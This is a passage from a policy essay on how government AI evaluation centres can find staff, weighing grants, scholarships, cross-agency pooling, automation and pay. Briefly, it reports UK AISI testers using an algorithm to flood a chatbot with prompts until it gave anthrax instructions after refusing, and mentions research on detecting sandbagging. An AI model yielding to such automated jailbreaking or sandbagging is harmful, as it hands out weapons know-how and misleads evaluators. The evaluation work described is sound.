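Grants pay for research that an agency lacks the staff to do. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as intended, chose its first 60 projects in February 2026. The institute said it had raised £27 million with partners, enough for an average of £450,000 per project. Grants can reach people who would never move to London or pass British vetting. But grant holders set their own pace and cannot put other work aside when a developer provides a model for two weeks, so grants are more useful for improving methods than for testing models.

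Government grants may also produce future recruits. A doctoral student who spends three years detecting sandbagging on a grant will need less training than most applicants. But developers will also want to hire her, and grants don't usually require recipients to work for the government afterwards.

The American CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service scheme pays for students' degrees in cybersecurity in return for a period of work in government. OPM is recruiting some of them for the Tech Force's cybersecurity jobs, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Opens Applications for New Cybersecurity Role*. A similar scholarship for machine-learning students who agreed to work as evaluators would be fairly cheap, but it would take several years to produce any evaluators. It would also depend on agencies having jobs when the students graduate, which the recent cuts make less certain.

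Beginners can build harnesses, run tests and read transcripts, though they cannot judge a weapon design. Davies was leading a red team at 25. But beginners need experienced people to learn from, so an agency that hires only beginners will have trouble using them.

### One team for many agencies

Pooling staff across agencies is most useful for rare skills. Suppose three agencies each need a virologist for 80 days a year. If each hires its own, all three virologists will spend most of their time on other work. Together the agencies need 240 days, so two virologists could do the work, cover for each other and check each other's conclusions.

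The US Digital Service, now called the U.S. DOGE Service, is the main American example of pooling staff across agencies. Its staff, most of them from private companies, work at about a dozen agencies on two-year terms that they can usually renew once. Agencies in the Tech Force search for candidates together, but each hires its own staff.

A shared team is also easy to abolish. The government closed 18F, another group of technologists who worked for many agencies, in March 2025, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). Each agency that used 18F lost only part of its technical help, so perhaps none had much reason to defend it.

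Pooling also fails when agencies need the team for different tests in the same week. Their requests often coincide because one frontier model release alarms several agencies at once. If they all want to know the same thing, the team can run one test and send every agency the result. But the NSA might want a classified cyber test while the Energy Department wants a nuclear one, and both might need the same machine-learning engineers. The agencies would have to agree in advance on who goes first.

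Agencies can share equipment more easily than people. A draft bill from June 2026 would have had the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation set up testbeds where public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Japan and South Korea have placed their institutes inside larger public bodies, whose existing staff can help.

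### How much work software can take over

Evaluators already automate much of their work. When the New York Times visited UK AISI, four experts were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. After it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, more than any team could have typed, until it complied. But the experts chose the target, and they had to know whether the recipe would work.

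By a rough calculation, automation could cut the number of staff a centre needs by about a quarter. A centre that carries out 20 reviews a year, each taking 30 days, needs about four teams and 53 people. If running tests, grading answers and searching transcripts take up 40% of staff time on a review, and software cuts this by three quarters, each review takes 30% less work. If staff time determines a review's length, each one then takes 21 days. The average number of open reviews falls from 1.6 to about 1.2, and three teams can keep queues as rare as four did before. The centre would then need 40 people.

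The staff time these tools save could easily disappear, because evaluators usually run more tests when each one takes less work. If software flags 2% of transcripts for a person to read, and each takes half an hour, 10,000 transcripts mean 100 hours of reading. A centre that uses its new tools to produce 100,000 transcripts would learn more about the model, but it would need 1,000 hours of reading, which is more than half a working year for one person.

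AI graders and testers also have something like a conflict of interest. If a centre uses Claude to grade Claude, the grader may miss faults it shares with the tested model. The developer could also log any secret questions sent to it for grading. Evaluators can use a grader from another company or one that runs on their own computers.

Some tasks will need experts for longer than others. Experts must decide which harms to test for, whether an attack failed because of the model or a bad setup, and whether a strange result is cheating or a new kind of ability. Someone also has to approve dangerous tests and take responsibility if they go wrong. Agencies short of staff should therefore automate grading and transcript searches first, and spend the time saved on these decisions.

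### Comparing the methods

The ratings below are rough judgements. "Independence" means independence from AI developers.

| Method | Speed | Cost | Independence | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special pay and fast hiring | Fast, apart from vetting | High | Good if former developer staff stay away from their old employers' models | Fair; stress and family reasons still take people away |
| Two-year direct hiring | Medium; the Tech Force took 11 months to place 500 people | Moderate | Fair; recruits may want jobs with developers | Poor without a route to a permanent post |
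| Secondment from laboratories and universities | Fast for people with clearances | Moderate | Good | Poor; people return to their employers |
| Managers on leave from developers | Medium; ethics reviews take time | Moderate | Poor | Poor |
| Contracts and research agreements | Medium to slow for a new test | Low to high | Depends on the company's owners and clients | The company keeps the expertise |
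| Grants and training | Slow; often years | Low to moderate | Usually good | Uncertain unless recipients owe a period of service |
| Pooling | Fast once the team exists | Low for each agency | Good | Depends on lasting political support |
| Automation | Fast for routine tests | Low for each test | Depends on who made the software | Does not apply |

A centre can use different methods for different jobs. Secondment or pooling makes most sense for virologists and weapons scientists, because a single agency needs them only part of the time. Two-year recruits can build harnesses and run routine tests. Companies can build cyber ranges and question sets if the centre has someone who can check their work.

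Special pay is most useful for machine-learning engineers and hackers, because developers compete hardest for them and every review needs them. They would fill about 27 of the posts in a centre of 53 people. Paying each of them an extra $100,000 a year would cost $2.7 million annually, which is more than a quarter of CAISSI's regular budget but far less than the cost of raising everyone's pay. The extra pay would bring the centre's highest advertised salary to about $297,000, still $23,000 below the lowest salary Anthropic offered for a cyber evaluator.
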